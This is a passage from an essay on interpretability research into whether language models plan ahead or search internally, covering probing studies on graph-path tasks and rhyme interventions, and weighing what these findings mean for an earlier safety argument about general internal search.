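A network that searched would have to represent continuations it doesn't end up using. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for signs of these unused continuations in small transformers they had trained. They compressed a network's activity during the prompt into a short code, did the same for its activity at later steps, and estimated the mutual information between the codes.

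How far ahead the activity carried information depended on the task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, it carried only about a fifth as much information about the tenth step after the first as about the first step. When the network had to find a path through a graph, the information about later steps remained high. On short paths, the prompt activity revealed more about the second intermediate node than about the first, as expected if the network worked backwards from the goal.

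Each of these graphs contained two correct paths and a decoy. When the network found one correct path, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information its activity contained about the other. On short paths, the activity contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy, and the network was right 92% of the time. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45 and the accuracy was 60%.

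A beam search that kept both correct paths would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler calculation. The network could mark every node that can reach the goal, all at once, without building and comparing two complete paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also didn't change the network's activity to see whether the output changed, so the unused path may be present without affecting the next token, like "Austin" at the word "Texas".

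The interventions on articles and rhymes establish causes, but the mechanisms they reveal look more like Byrnes's picture than Maxwell's. In both cases, a representation of the expected noun or sound makes some of the preceding words more likely. Hanna and Ameisen describe no step at which a network completes several candidate lines, scores them and chooses one. Their circuits also don't divide into a predictor that doesn't use lookahead and a lookahead part that corrects the predictor's output, the division nostalgebraist doubted.

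Maxwell's safety worry depended on a search general enough to use for other purposes. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions, account for most of the effect of changing a rhyme. In four examples, copying only these heads' altered activity reproduced 59% to 93% of the change. Maar and colleagues found that these heads contribute little when the model answers questions, and that a different head matters for that task. Hanna and Ameisen likewise concluded that models learn planning piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks.

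These findings count against a single general search in the models studied, but they don't show that training can't produce one. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far behind current systems. Hanna and Ameisen expect training on a model's own generated text to encourage more planning, because the model then has to continue from its own badly chosen words. The 2020 argument concerned only training on fixed text.
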